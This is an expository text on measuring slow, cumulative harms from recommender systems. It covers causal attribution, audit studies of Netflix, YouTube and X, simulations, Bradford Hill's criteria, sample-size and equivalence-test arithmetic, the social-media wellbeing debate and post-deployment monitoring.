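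Researchers can divide the 12 orders between the ranking and the discounts by averaging each one's effect over both sequences, which gives (2 + 8)/2 = 5 for the ranking and (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for the discounts. These averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the total. A company that wants to know how many orders it would lose by switching off only the ranking today needs the 8 instead, because the discounts would still be in place.

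When parts of a recommender overlap, removing one may change nothing because another does the same job. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FunnelAudit*, using a film recommender they built from public data. Nine methods each nominated up to 200 films for a user. Software merged the nominations into a shortlist of 200, and a final model chose ten to display. For one user, *Mary Poppins* came 15th, so it was not displayed. Switching off one particular method made no difference, and switching off three others still left the film out. Switching off all four moved it up to sixth place. The first method had never nominated *Mary Poppins*, but it had been supporting rival films.

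The same study covered almost 259,000 cases of a film, product or other item appearing or failing to appear. Switching off one component at a time revealed at most 7.45% of the instances in which a component was responsible in this wider sense. The study did not measure harm or test a live platform, but it shows why a company can't clear its recommender by removing components one at a time and finding no change. The company also needs to test removing several together.

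### What people would have chosen anyway

Recommenders show people items they are already likely to want, so comparing those who received a recommendation with those who didn't exaggerates its effect. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Netflix, estimated the size of this exaggeration in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They used the viewing records of about two million American Netflix users over 35 days in February and March 2025.

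They compared the chance that people watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They then divided the gap into three parts:

gap = selection + exposure + targeting

Selection made up 51.3% of the gap. This part would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix recommends titles to people who are more likely to watch them anyway. Exposure, the effect of recommending the title to an average user, made up 6.8%. Targeting, the extra effect of recommending it to people who respond more strongly than average, made up 41.9%. The recommendation therefore caused about 49% of the gap, and a researcher who attributed the whole gap to it would overestimate its effect by a factor of about two.

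To separate the recommender's effect from users' tastes and the content on offer, Zielnicki and colleagues assumed that differences in what Netflix recommended to similar users were effectively random. They tested their model against an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

The model also predicts that if Netflix replaced its recommender, people would watch something on a given day 16% less often with random recommendations, 12% less often with the most popular titles and 4% less often with the type of algorithm that Netflix used a decade earlier. These are effects on viewing, not on wellbeing, but a delivery company could run the same analysis on unhealthy orders.

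Selection is the hardest part to interpret for slow harm. The model estimates people's tastes from their viewing history, which years of recommendations have influenced. Some of the 51.3% could therefore be a delayed effect of the recommender.

### Counterfactual bots

Outsiders can observe what happens when an account blindly follows a platform's recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) did this in early 2023 with automated accounts that first copied a real person's viewing.

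1. The researchers took 125 viewing histories, each of 120 YouTube videos, from a panel that had recorded Americans' desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022. They deliberately included many histories heavy in far-right videos, which made up only about 1% of the total.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos of the same history. YouTube therefore had the same information about the tastes of all four.
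3. One bot continued with the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations: the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar or a random video from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored the videos by the political leaning of their channels. They then compared the bot that copied the person with the three that followed recommendations.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied real people. The difference was small for centrist viewing histories and largest for histories with the most far-right videos. Even people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more partisan content than bots with the same history that followed recommendations.

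Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing habits change. Some bots copied a far-right viewer's history for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long instead of 30, the homepage took longer to adapt but the sidebar did not.

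This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not, on average, push heavy viewers of partisan videos further towards the extremes. It does not apply to YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce recommendations of borderline content. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories did not include viewing on phones. Recommendations could also have a moderating effect on heavy viewers and a harmful effect on others, and Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak's more recent audit of YouTube's homepage found a split of this kind.

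The comparison is also limited because the people in the panel saw recommendations too, and may have discovered some of the far-right channels that way. The study therefore compares blindly following recommendations with normal YouTube use, and does not estimate what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender.

### What bots cannot show

A bot has no mood, body or beliefs, so it can't show how recommendations change people. If months of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, that taste would already be part of the history the bots copied, and the analysis would count it as the person's own preference.

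More realistic bots do not solve this problem. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. An AI model, rather than a script, controlled each account. It read each post and, following one of 14 personas, decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did.

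Morosini and colleagues kept each persona fixed so that they could change the age, gender or location on a profile without changing the account's behaviour. This isolates the platform's response to those details, but it also means an agent's persona is the same after three weeks of hostile posts as it was at the start. Researchers can use bots to measure what a system recommends to a certain kind of person, but they need human participants, as in the experiments that switched people's feeds, to find out whether that person then changes.

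### Does a food recommender cause bad habits or reflect them?

To separate a recommender's effect from users' tastes, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, connect a recommender to simulated users whose tastes the researchers control. At each step, the recommender produces a list, the user picks an item, and the recommender adds that choice to the user's history. Some of the users have no preferences and choose at random, so if their choices drift in one direction, their tastes can't be the reason.

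Other simulated users have a preference of a set strength, α. If the items were dishes, for example, a user's chance of picking each one could be proportional to e^α for a burger and to 1 for a salad. The table shows how often two such users would pick a burger from a list of ten dishes.

| Simulated user | Random list: 5 burgers, 5 salads | App's list: 8 burgers, 2 salads |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (α = 0) | 50% | 80% |
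| Likes burgers (α = 1) | 73% | 92% |

The app's list adds 30 percentage points for the user with no preference but less than 20 for the one who likes burgers, who would often have chosen one anyway. Taste and ranking, like ranking and discounts, don't have separate effects that add up. The result also depends on the food on offer. If 80% of the dishes sold locally were burgers, a random list would contain about eight too, and the app's ranking would add nothing.

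Yao and colleagues studied whether recommenders favour popular items, using a film dataset and a large commercial system. In the commercial system, users with no preferences started with a random item, which was on average more popular than about 50% of the catalogue. The first recommendation they chose was more popular than about 83%. After that, popularity changed little on average over 50 steps, although it rose for some users and fell for others. With the film data, popularity also jumped at first but then declined over 150 steps, so testing only a single recommendation would have exaggerated the long-run effect.

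### Rising diversity in a snapshot, falling diversity over time

Yao and colleagues did not retrain their recommenders during the simulation. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, retrained theirs every month for two simulated years. They started with real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music service Last.fm, tested eight recommendation algorithms, and varied the share of choices that users took from the recommendations, from none to all.

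In the newer study, individual users' consumption became steadily less varied over time, however much they relied on recommendations. Yet at the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption than those who relied on them less, a pattern that was clear for music but weak for shopping. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), by the same team, had reported a similar result for shopping and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. Given the decline over time, the team describes this apparent increase as illusory.

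The fall in diversity over time doesn't by itself show that the recommender narrowed consumption, because diversity also fell among simulated users who took none of their choices from recommendations. The comparison at a single date isolates the recommender's effect, and it suggests that people's consumption was more varied with recommendations than it would have been without them. The trend is still useful, because a company that looked only at the single-date comparison might wrongly conclude that its users' consumption was becoming more varied.

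The trend depends heavily on how the researchers assumed people choose. When simulated users ignored the recommendations, 40% of their options came from the items they already consumed most, 40% from the items most popular with everyone and 20% from items they had never tried. People who choose this way may well narrow their habits even without a recommender. The measure of diversity also covers only how evenly people spread their consumption across items they have already chosen, so someone who only ever ordered one dish would count as perfectly diverse.

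Simulated users have the tastes, habits and capacity for boredom that researchers give them. Simulations can show how a harm might arise and what pattern it would leave in real data, but estimating its size requires data from real people.

### Checks on a causal claim

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem when they had to decide whether smoking caused lung cancer. In a 1965 lecture, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose and response, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not intend them as a checklist, though people have often used them as one. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) points out that Hill warned that none of them could provide "indisputable evidence for or against the cause-and-effect hypothesis". *The role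 of causal criteria in causal inferences* (2009) argues that meeting the criteria does not by itself justify a causal conclusion.

In *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (2020), Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues compared Bradford Hill's viewpoints with newer methods. They found specificity, the idea that one cause has one effect, of little use because most exposures have many effects. They recommended negative controls instead, which are outcomes or exposures that should show no effect. In their example, researchers suspect that alcohol makes people more vulnerable to tuberculosis, but overcrowded housing could lead to both drinking and tuberculosis. Overcrowding also spreads head lice, which alcohol does not cause. If drinkers still have more head lice after the researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment was inadequate, and the tuberculosis result is doubtful too.

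In a study of delivery apps and weight, missed eye tests could serve as a negative control. Long working hours might cause people both to order more takeaways and to miss eye tests, but the order of a restaurant list should not affect eye tests. Currie and colleagues made a similar check when they used restaurants that did not sell fast food as a comparison. A negative control can reveal only the confounders it shares with the main comparison, so eye tests would not help if the confounder were a taste for fried food.

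Hill saw the rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes people smoked as evidence that smoking caused them. Shimonovich and colleagues warn that confounding can easily produce such a pattern. Long working hours, for example, could make people both order more deliveries and gain weight, even if the orders are harmless. In a feedback loop, the outcome also partly determines the dose. A dose-response pattern is much more convincing when researchers assign the dose, as Pandora did with advertising. A delivery company could randomly assign customers to see a list with none, half or all of it personalised. Finding no gradient would not prove safety, though, because some harms appear only above a threshold.

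Timing is the only one of Hill's viewpoints that a causal claim must satisfy, because a cause has to come before its effect. Hill thought timing was particularly relevant to diseases that develop slowly. To establish the order in a feedback loop, researchers need to measure exposure and mood repeatedly. They can then check whether exposure in one month predicts mood in the next among people who started with the same mood, and whether mood predicts later exposure. The Facebook college study had an advantage because the site's arrival on campus did not depend on how any one student felt.

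Hill's category of "experiment" included what happens when people remove a suspected cause, for example by giving up smoking. If a randomly chosen group improved after losing personalised ranking, that would be strong evidence that the ranking had done harm. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because an effect may outlast its cause, as the experiment on X suggested. What someone watched on YouTube may still affect them after it stops affecting their sidebar recommendations, which may happen within 30 videos.

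Agreement between studies is most persuasive when their weaknesses differ. Hill put considerable weight on similar results from different methods, and Shimonovich and colleagues add that studies can agree because they share the same bias. Ten surveys that all rely on remembered screen time, for example, may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose that a comparison of towns probably overstates an app's effect on weight because the company launched where people were already gaining weight, while a study of customers who stayed with the app understates it because the worst affected left. If both studies find an extra half-kilogram, it is hard to think of one error that would explain both results.

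Hill's other viewpoints are less useful for recommenders. A strong association is harder to attribute to other causes, but slow harms from a recommender will usually be small. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, an effect is large if it at least doubles or halves a risk. A ranking that raised obesity from 25% to 26% would increase the risk by only 4%, yet 10,000 more people in every million would be obese. The strength of an association also depends on what other causes are present. In invented data from Shimonovich and colleagues, drinking raises the risk of tuberculosis from 20% to 60% in uncrowded homes but only from 70% to 90% in crowded ones, where many people would have become ill anyway.

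Plausibility depends on what scientists already know, and people can easily think of a plausible way for a recommender to cause almost any harm. Shimonovich and colleagues found little use for coherence (consistency with existing knowledge) or analogy. Comparing social media to cigarettes is an analogy, which gives a reason to investigate rather than evidence of harm.

### Harm to a population and harm to one person

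Even if researchers establish that a recommender harmed a population, they may be unable to tell which people it harmed. Suppose 100,000 people use a video feed for three years, and 5,500 of them develop depression. A good experiment shows that only 5,000 would have done so with a chronological feed. The share of cases due to the ranking is:

(5,500 − 5,000) / 5,500 = 9%

The ranking caused 500 extra cases of depression, which is serious. But if we know nothing else about a user with depression, the best estimate from these figures is a 9% chance that they would have avoided it with the chronological feed. That chance would be 50% if the ranking had doubled the number of cases.

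More information about a person can move the estimate far from the 9% average. Suppose 5,000 of the users had a history of depression, and the ranking raised the number of cases among them from 350 to 750. It would then account for 53% of the cases in that group. Among the other 95,000 users, cases would have risen from 4,650 to 4,750, so the ranking would account for only 2%.

The calculation can also miss some of the harm. If the ranking caused 700 cases and prevented 200 others, the net increase would still be 500, but the ranking would have caused about 13% of the cases. It might also have made some people ill two years earlier than otherwise. These people would count as cases with either feed, so the calculation would ignore those two years.

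Finding another cause of a harm does not rule out the recommender as a cause. Epidemiologists often treat a disease as the result of several causes that produce it only in combination. If someone became depressed because of loneliness, poor sleep and a gloomy feed, and would have stayed well had any one of them been absent, all three caused the illness. Such a case counts towards the share due to each cause, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

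One teenager's logs can show that the app recommended 200 videos about dieting before they became ill, and an audit like the one in *FunnelAudit* can identify which component selected a particular video, but neither shows what would have happened to the teenager with a different feed. For an effect that appears and fades quickly, such as lost sleep, a volunteer could switch between two feeds in randomly chosen weeks and compare how they slept with each. That doesn't work for an illness that takes three years to develop, because the same person can't repeat those years with a different feed.

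## Detecting small effects and reading null results

A study with too few people will probably miss the small differences that slow harm produces, while a very large study may detect a small difference caused by bias rather than by the recommender.

### How many people a study needs

For an experiment with two equal groups, a standard rule gives the number of people needed in each:

people per group = 15.7 / d²

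Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The rule gives the study 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of that size. The rule also assumes a two-sided 5% test, which would give a false positive in one study in twenty if there were no effect. These two choices give the 15.7, which is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)².

A study comparing two equal groups needs about 2,170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Braghieri and colleagues estimated an effect of that size on students' mental health when Facebook arrived at American colleges. To detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, the same study would need about 156,800 people per group.

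Researchers who can't choose their sample size can use the same reasoning to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. It is about 2.8 times the standard error. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) suggests that if the minimum detectable effect is unrealistically large, researchers can use it to argue for more participants.

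The calculation also helps after a study has found no effect. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes an experiment on whether making software look popular attracts more downloads. The standard error was about 30,800 downloads, so the minimum detectable effect was about 86,200, or 83% of the average number of downloads. The experiment would probably have missed a 50% increase. It could have detected a much smaller change in the median, about one download beyond the 100 that the intervention itself added. But a median barely moves when only one person in twenty is affected, so it is a poor measure of harm to a minority.

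### When people share a place

The rule assumes that each person provides independent information, which people in the same town do not. When researchers compare whole towns, they have to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (people per place − 1) × correlation within places

With 500 people per place and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. Detecting an effect of 0.085 then takes about 13,000 people per group, spread over 26 places.

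Adding more people from the same towns hardly helps. If the correlation between residents' outcomes is 0.01, 500 people in one town provide about as much information as 83 independent people, and 5,000 provide about as much as 98. The total can never exceed 100, however many residents take part, so researchers need more towns.

The Facebook study had about 360,000 survey responses, but its standard error was 0.033, the same as in a simple experiment with about 1,840 independent people in each group. The study's minimum detectable effect was about 0.092, slightly more than the effect it found. Some of the lost precision is due to students sharing colleges, and some to the extra uncertainty from subtracting one change from another.

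### Waiting longer instead of recruiting more

If a harm accumulates, researchers can also make it easier to detect by waiting. In the earlier stock model, where 98% of the effect carries over each week, the effect after six weeks is 0.0114 standard deviations, which takes about 120,000 people per group to detect. After a year the effect is 0.065, which takes about 3,700 people per group, and in the long run it is 0.1, which takes about 1,570. The year-long study also needs fewer person-weeks, about 190,000 per group compared with 720,000 for the six-week study.

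The advantage of waiting shrinks if researchers also measure weight at the start. They can then compare changes in weight, which vary much less between people than weight itself does, especially over a short period. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 kg over six weeks and 5 kg over three years. The model's effect is about 0.17 kg after six weeks and 1.4 kg after three years, so the study needs about 1,200 people per group for the short period and 190 for the long one. Waiting still helps, but dropout can cancel much of the benefit, and an effect that fades is easier to find early.

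### Why a small average can matter

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in the 1980s that many people at a small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at a high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Each mother under 30 had a very low risk, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 or over, who had the highest risk, had only 13%. Rose concluded that shifting a whole population slightly could prevent more disease than treating the people most at risk.

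The same arithmetic applies to weight. If BMI is normally distributed around 24 with a standard deviation of 4, about 6.7% of people are above the obesity threshold of 30. Raising everyone's BMI by 0.16, the national estimate from the Indonesian study of super-apps, increases that share to 7.2%. In a population of one million adults, that is about 5,300 more people with obesity, even though a person of average height gains less than half a kilogram.

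The 5,300 figure can also mislead, because those people were already within 0.16 points of the threshold and their health did not suddenly worsen when they crossed it. The harm is a slight increase in risk for everyone, and counting the people who cross the threshold is a convenient way to show its scale.

Rose also warned that a cause is hardest to identify when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies of individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited differences would separate the sick from the healthy. Similarly, if every user of an app has a personalised feed, comparing users can show who is most vulnerable to it but not how much harm it does to them all.

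In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) apply Rose's kind of calculation to depression. They start from experiments in which people cut their social media use and their wellbeing improved by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. On a common wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores are normally distributed, about 7.7% of people would score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations would reduce this to 5.0%, which matches Haidt and Rausch's estimate that depression would fall by roughly a third.

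The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that an effect measured over a few weeks in volunteers applies equally to everyone, including people who are already severely depressed. If the benefit went mainly to people with ordinary scores, few would cross the threshold. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, makes the argument more cautiously. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the institute accepts that many scholars would consider an effect of 0.09 standard deviations fairly trivial, but argues that it could still add up to substantial harm across millions of young people.

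### When a small effect may be bias

Rose's argument applies only if the small effect is real. Random error shrinks as a sample grows, but bias does not. If a confounder creates a false association of 0.01, a study with a standard error of 0.05 will not detect it. A very large study with a standard error of 0.002 will find an association five standard errors from zero, which looks like firm evidence of a real effect.

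This problem is central to a long dispute about screen use and adolescent wellbeing. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain, collected between 2007 and 2016. They used specification curve analysis, in which researchers list the defensible ways to analyse the data, run all or a large sample of them, and report the range of results. The method is useful for public datasets because researchers who use them can't prove they chose their analysis before seeing the data.

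Orben describes the work in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. The British survey alone allowed 603,979,752 analyses. It had 24 wellbeing questions for teenagers and 25 for their carers. Averaging every possible combination of questions within each list gives about 50 million measures of wellbeing. Researchers could pair each of these with any of six measures of technology use, with or without adjusting for family background. Orben ran 20,004 of these analyses.

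In the median analysis of each of the three surveys, wellbeing was between 0.005 and 0.035 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of technology use. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which Orben considered probably too small to justify a change in policy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019) reported that eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with wellbeing as technology use did, wearing glasses had a more negative one, and the association for being bullied was 4.3 times as large.

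Critics objected to using explained variation to measure importance. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, responded to a related paper by Orben and Przybylski. In that paper's main dataset, they found that heavy users of social media were twice as likely as light users to be depressed, a pattern that a straight-line correlation can obscure. A difference this large is compatible with little explained variation. Suppose that a tenth of teenagers are heavy users, and that 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. The rate of depression is then twice as high among heavy users, but heavy use explains less than 1% of the variation in who is depressed.

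They also objected that many of the 2019 analyses covered television or video games rather than social media, and that some adjusted for how close teenagers felt to their parents. If social media damages that relationship and this lowers mood, the adjustment removes part of the harm from the estimate. Haidt and Rausch point to a reanalysis of the same surveys that separated social media from other screens and girls from boys. Among girls, the median association between social media use and mental health ranged from −0.11 to −0.24.

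The critics are right that explained variation is a poor guide to harm and that findings about television are weak evidence about social media. But a larger correlation can also come from confounding or from unhappy girls spending more time online. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) used simulations and specification curves to show how models that ignore such factors lead to biased conclusions. The potato comparison is most useful as a negative control. Potatoes presumably don't make teenagers unhappy, so their association indicates how large a correlation confounding alone can produce in these surveys. The overall correlation for screens was hardly larger, while the correlation for girls and social media was several times as large.

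More recent work has not ended the dispute. Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found a mix of small effects and no effects. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* surveyed 1,195 Australians yearly until 2022. Using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). The study describes this as a small increase in risk, but if social media caused it, about one in 16 heavier users would have developed high depressive symptoms as a result.

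Randomised experiments provide better evidence about cause. Haidt and Rausch cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants in which using less social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. But participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect to feel better after a break may say they do. The trials also measure the effect of whole platforms rather than of their recommenders.

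The two sides also disagree about how to combine evidence. Critics accuse the sceptics of "blending" different years, ages, countries and technologies until any harm disappears from the results. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that this misunderstands their methods, and that they had not, for instance, reported one result for all years combined. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

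### Averages that hide harm to a minority

An average rise in BMI of 0.16 could mean that everyone gained 0.16 points, or that 4% of people gained four points each and the rest gained nothing. For someone 1.60 metres tall, four points is about 10 kg. In the earlier example, a gain spread evenly raised obesity from 6.7% to 7.2%, but the concentrated gain would raise it to about 7.6%. Researchers can look for a concentrated gain by comparing how many people in each group gained more than, say, 5 kg.

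In *From days to months*, 479 adolescents kept a diary of their stress and social media use for 100 days. The average daily association was negligible, at 0.03, but more use went with more stress for 37% of participants, less stress for 14%, and no change for 49%. Over a month, the average association rose to 0.13, and the share for whom more use went with more stress rose to 73%.

The monthly figures are consistent with cumulative harm, but there are other explanations. Averaging over a month removes much of the random variation between days, which can raise a standardised association even if each hour of use has the same effect. Exams or a family crisis can also increase both stress and phone use for weeks.

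The estimated shares of people harmed or helped are less certain than they look. Participants completed about 92 diaries each, so a correlation calculated separately for each person would have a standard error of about 0.10. If social media affected nobody, and researchers counted any correlation stronger than 0.05 in either direction as an effect, about 31% of participants would appear harmed and another 31% helped by chance alone. Statistical models that pool information across participants reduce this problem but do not remove it.

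Studies also differ widely on the share of people affected. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, surveyed adolescents six times a day for a week and found that 46% felt better after passive use, such as scrolling, and 10% felt worse. *Changing or stable?* compared social media's effect on the same adolescents' wellbeing in two separate studies. The correlation was only 0.11, so the first study's results could hardly have predicted whom social media would affect most in the second. Vulnerability may change as teenagers grow up, or the individual estimates may be mostly noise.

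### Choosing groups and outcomes in advance

If researchers know which users are vulnerable, they can study those users directly and need far fewer participants. For example, if only the vulnerable 4% of users gain weight, and they gain four BMI points, the average effect across all users is 0.04 standard deviations, which takes 9,800 people per group to detect. Among the vulnerable users, the effect is one standard deviation, which takes 16 people per group.

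Searching for an affected subgroup after the results are in risks finding one by chance. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups or outcomes at the 5% significance level and the recommender affects none of them, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). A study that measures weight, sleep and mood separately for boys and girls in four age bands has 24 tests.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each result has to pass a threshold of 0.25%. This nearly doubles the number of people needed for the same power. Other corrections limit the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. They detect real effects more easily and suit an early search for possible harms, which researchers can then test in new data.

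Researchers can avoid much of the penalty by preregistering, which means publishing a plan before they analyse the data. They name one main outcome and a few subgroups, such as girls aged 11 to 13, give a reason for each subgroup, and label everything else exploratory. van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, using the diaries of the same 479 adolescents. Their main finding was that 60% experienced mostly negative effects across wellbeing, self-esteem and closeness to friends. A further 13.6% experienced harm on one measure and benefit on another, which a combined score would have hidden. Their exploratory analyses gave negative results for TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and positive or null results for Snapchat and WhatsApp. These exploratory results need confirmation.

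A significant result for girls and a non-significant one for boys does not show that the effect differs between them, because the two estimates may be nearly the same. Researchers have to test the difference directly. With equal numbers of boys and girls, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

### What a null result rules out

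*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) points out that researchers often wrongly conclude that an effect is absent because their result was not significant. The confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. The Indonesian study's interval for BMI ran from −0.02 to 0.34, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a gain of almost 900 grams for someone 1.60 metres tall. Its minimum detectable effect was about 0.25, so it would have missed a true effect of 0.16 more often than not. If it had found a significant effect, the estimate would have been at least 0.18, which exaggerates a true effect of 0.16.

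To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data exclude anything larger in either direction. The three-year trial specified earlier set this limit at 0.5 kg. Suppose that the trial has 1,570 people per group and that weight changes have a standard deviation of 5 kg. The standard error is then about 0.18 kg, and the estimate might fall in any of these places:

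| Extra weight with personalised ranking | 95% interval | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | −0.25 to 0.45 | Any effect is smaller than 0.5 kg |
| 0.3 kg | −0.05 to 0.65 | Neither harm nor its absence |
| 0.6 kg | 0.25 to 0.95 | Some weight gain, which may be less than 0.5 kg |
| 1.0 kg | 0.65 to 1.35 | Weight gain of more than 0.5 kg |

The equivalence test for the estimate of 0.1 kg consists of two one-sided tests. The estimate is 2.2 standard errors below the upper limit of 0.5 kg and 3.4 above the lower limit of −0.5 kg. Both distances exceed 1.64, the value required at the 5% level, so the trial excludes effects of 0.5 kg or more in either direction. A result can also pass both the ordinary test and the equivalence test. With ten times as many people, an estimate of 0.2 kg would be significantly above zero and significantly below 0.5 kg.

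The choice of limit can determine whether a ranking is declared safe, so researchers must set it before they see the results. A company that chose 3 kg could declare almost any ranking safe. Even 0.5 kg is lenient by Rose's standard, because for someone 1.60 metres tall it is about 0.2 BMI points, more than the 0.16-point increase that added 5,300 cases of obesity per million people.

The dispute over social media includes a clear example of an overstated null result. According to Haidt and Rausch, the psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found that using less social media improved mental health by an average of 0.088 standard deviations (interval −0.018 to 0.197). He concluded that the findings undermine the claim that cutting use would improve adolescents' mental health. But the interval includes both zero and benefits twice as large as the estimate, so the result supports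 neither side. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer breaks improved it by 0.156. The evidence is weaker because they divided the experiments after the average was known, but the pattern is plausible, since smokers who quit also feel worse at first.

### No effect, or too short to tell

A precise null result from a short study does not rule out a large long-term effect. Suppose a company tests a new feed on a million people per group for six weeks and finds an effect on mood of 0.002 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.001 to 0.005. This is excellent evidence that any harm in the first six weeks is tiny.

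The six-week result's implications for later years depend on how much of the effect carries over from week to week. In the stock model, the top of the interval corresponds to a long-run effect of about 0.01 if 90% carries over, 0.04 if 98% does and 0.08 if 99% does. The last figure is close to the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges. If everything carries over, the six-week result sets no upper limit on the long-run effect.

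To narrow down these possibilities, the company would have to keep some people in each group on their assigned feeds and measure their mood again after six months and after a year. If the effect were still near 0.002 after a year, a steadily accumulating harm would be much less likely, but a harm that begins only after several years of exposure would still be possible.

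## Monitoring a system while it is in use

A three-year trial of a restaurant ranking may be out of date before it ends, because the company will probably have replaced the ranking by then. Unlike a one-off study, post-deployment monitoring is the planned, repeated measurement of a system's effects while the public is using it. Drug and vaccine regulators already work this way, because trials before approval are too small and short to reveal every side effect.

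### Decisions to make in advance

Researchers should choose the outcomes, groups, comparison, testing schedule and response to an alarm before they see any results. If they choose afterwards, they can find harm or safety almost at will.

Monitoring should track an early measure that changes within weeks as well as the health outcome that matters. Companies can often calculate early measures from their own logs. An internal Meta presentation from August 2022 reported that 7.4% of Instagram's weekly teenage users were on the app at hours when using it probably displaces sleep for most people, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta in New Mexico. A monitoring team could check that figure every month and ask a smaller sample of users about their sleep twice a year.

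A random sample contains too few of the people most at risk. A survey of 10,000 users would include only about 100 from the heaviest-using 1%. Comparing 50 of these people with the other 50 would usually detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. With 1,000 heavy users in each group, the minimum detectable effect falls to about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers should identify heavy users from their behaviour before the comparison starts, because a ranking that keeps people watching longer would otherwise change who counts as a heavy user.

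Monitoring a system in use requires a baseline, but past figures alone can mislead. When American researchers were developing the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through patients' medical records, they tested their method on an old whooping cough vaccine. Earlier studies suggested that this vaccine caused more seizures than its replacement, but in the test it appeared to cause fewer. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that seizure rates in the records had changed substantially over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A comparison group measured over the same months avoids this problem, and a recommender company can create one by assigning users at random.

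Finally, the plan should specify the response to each alarm, because a company under commercial pressure could otherwise keep asking for more evidence. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests for side effects, with further checks whenever a result crossed the threshold. For a recommender, a first alarm might pause the rollout of a new ranking and start a second study, and a confirmed harm might require the company to change the ranking.

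### A holdout inside the company and a panel outside it

Lubin and colleagues designed a monitoring system that a court could impose on a social media company after a ruling or settlement. One part runs inside the company, and the other does not depend on the company's cooperation.

The internal part centres on a universal holdout, a group of users who receive no product updates for a set period, usually six or twelve months to match the company's engineering cycle. The company also gives outside experts access to its product experiments, including the results and the goals each team had to meet. The experts would then see, for example, if managers had approved a change that increased both viewing time and bullying. Finally, the company adds measures of harm, such as bad experiences, body dissatisfaction and lost sleep, to its ordinary tests.

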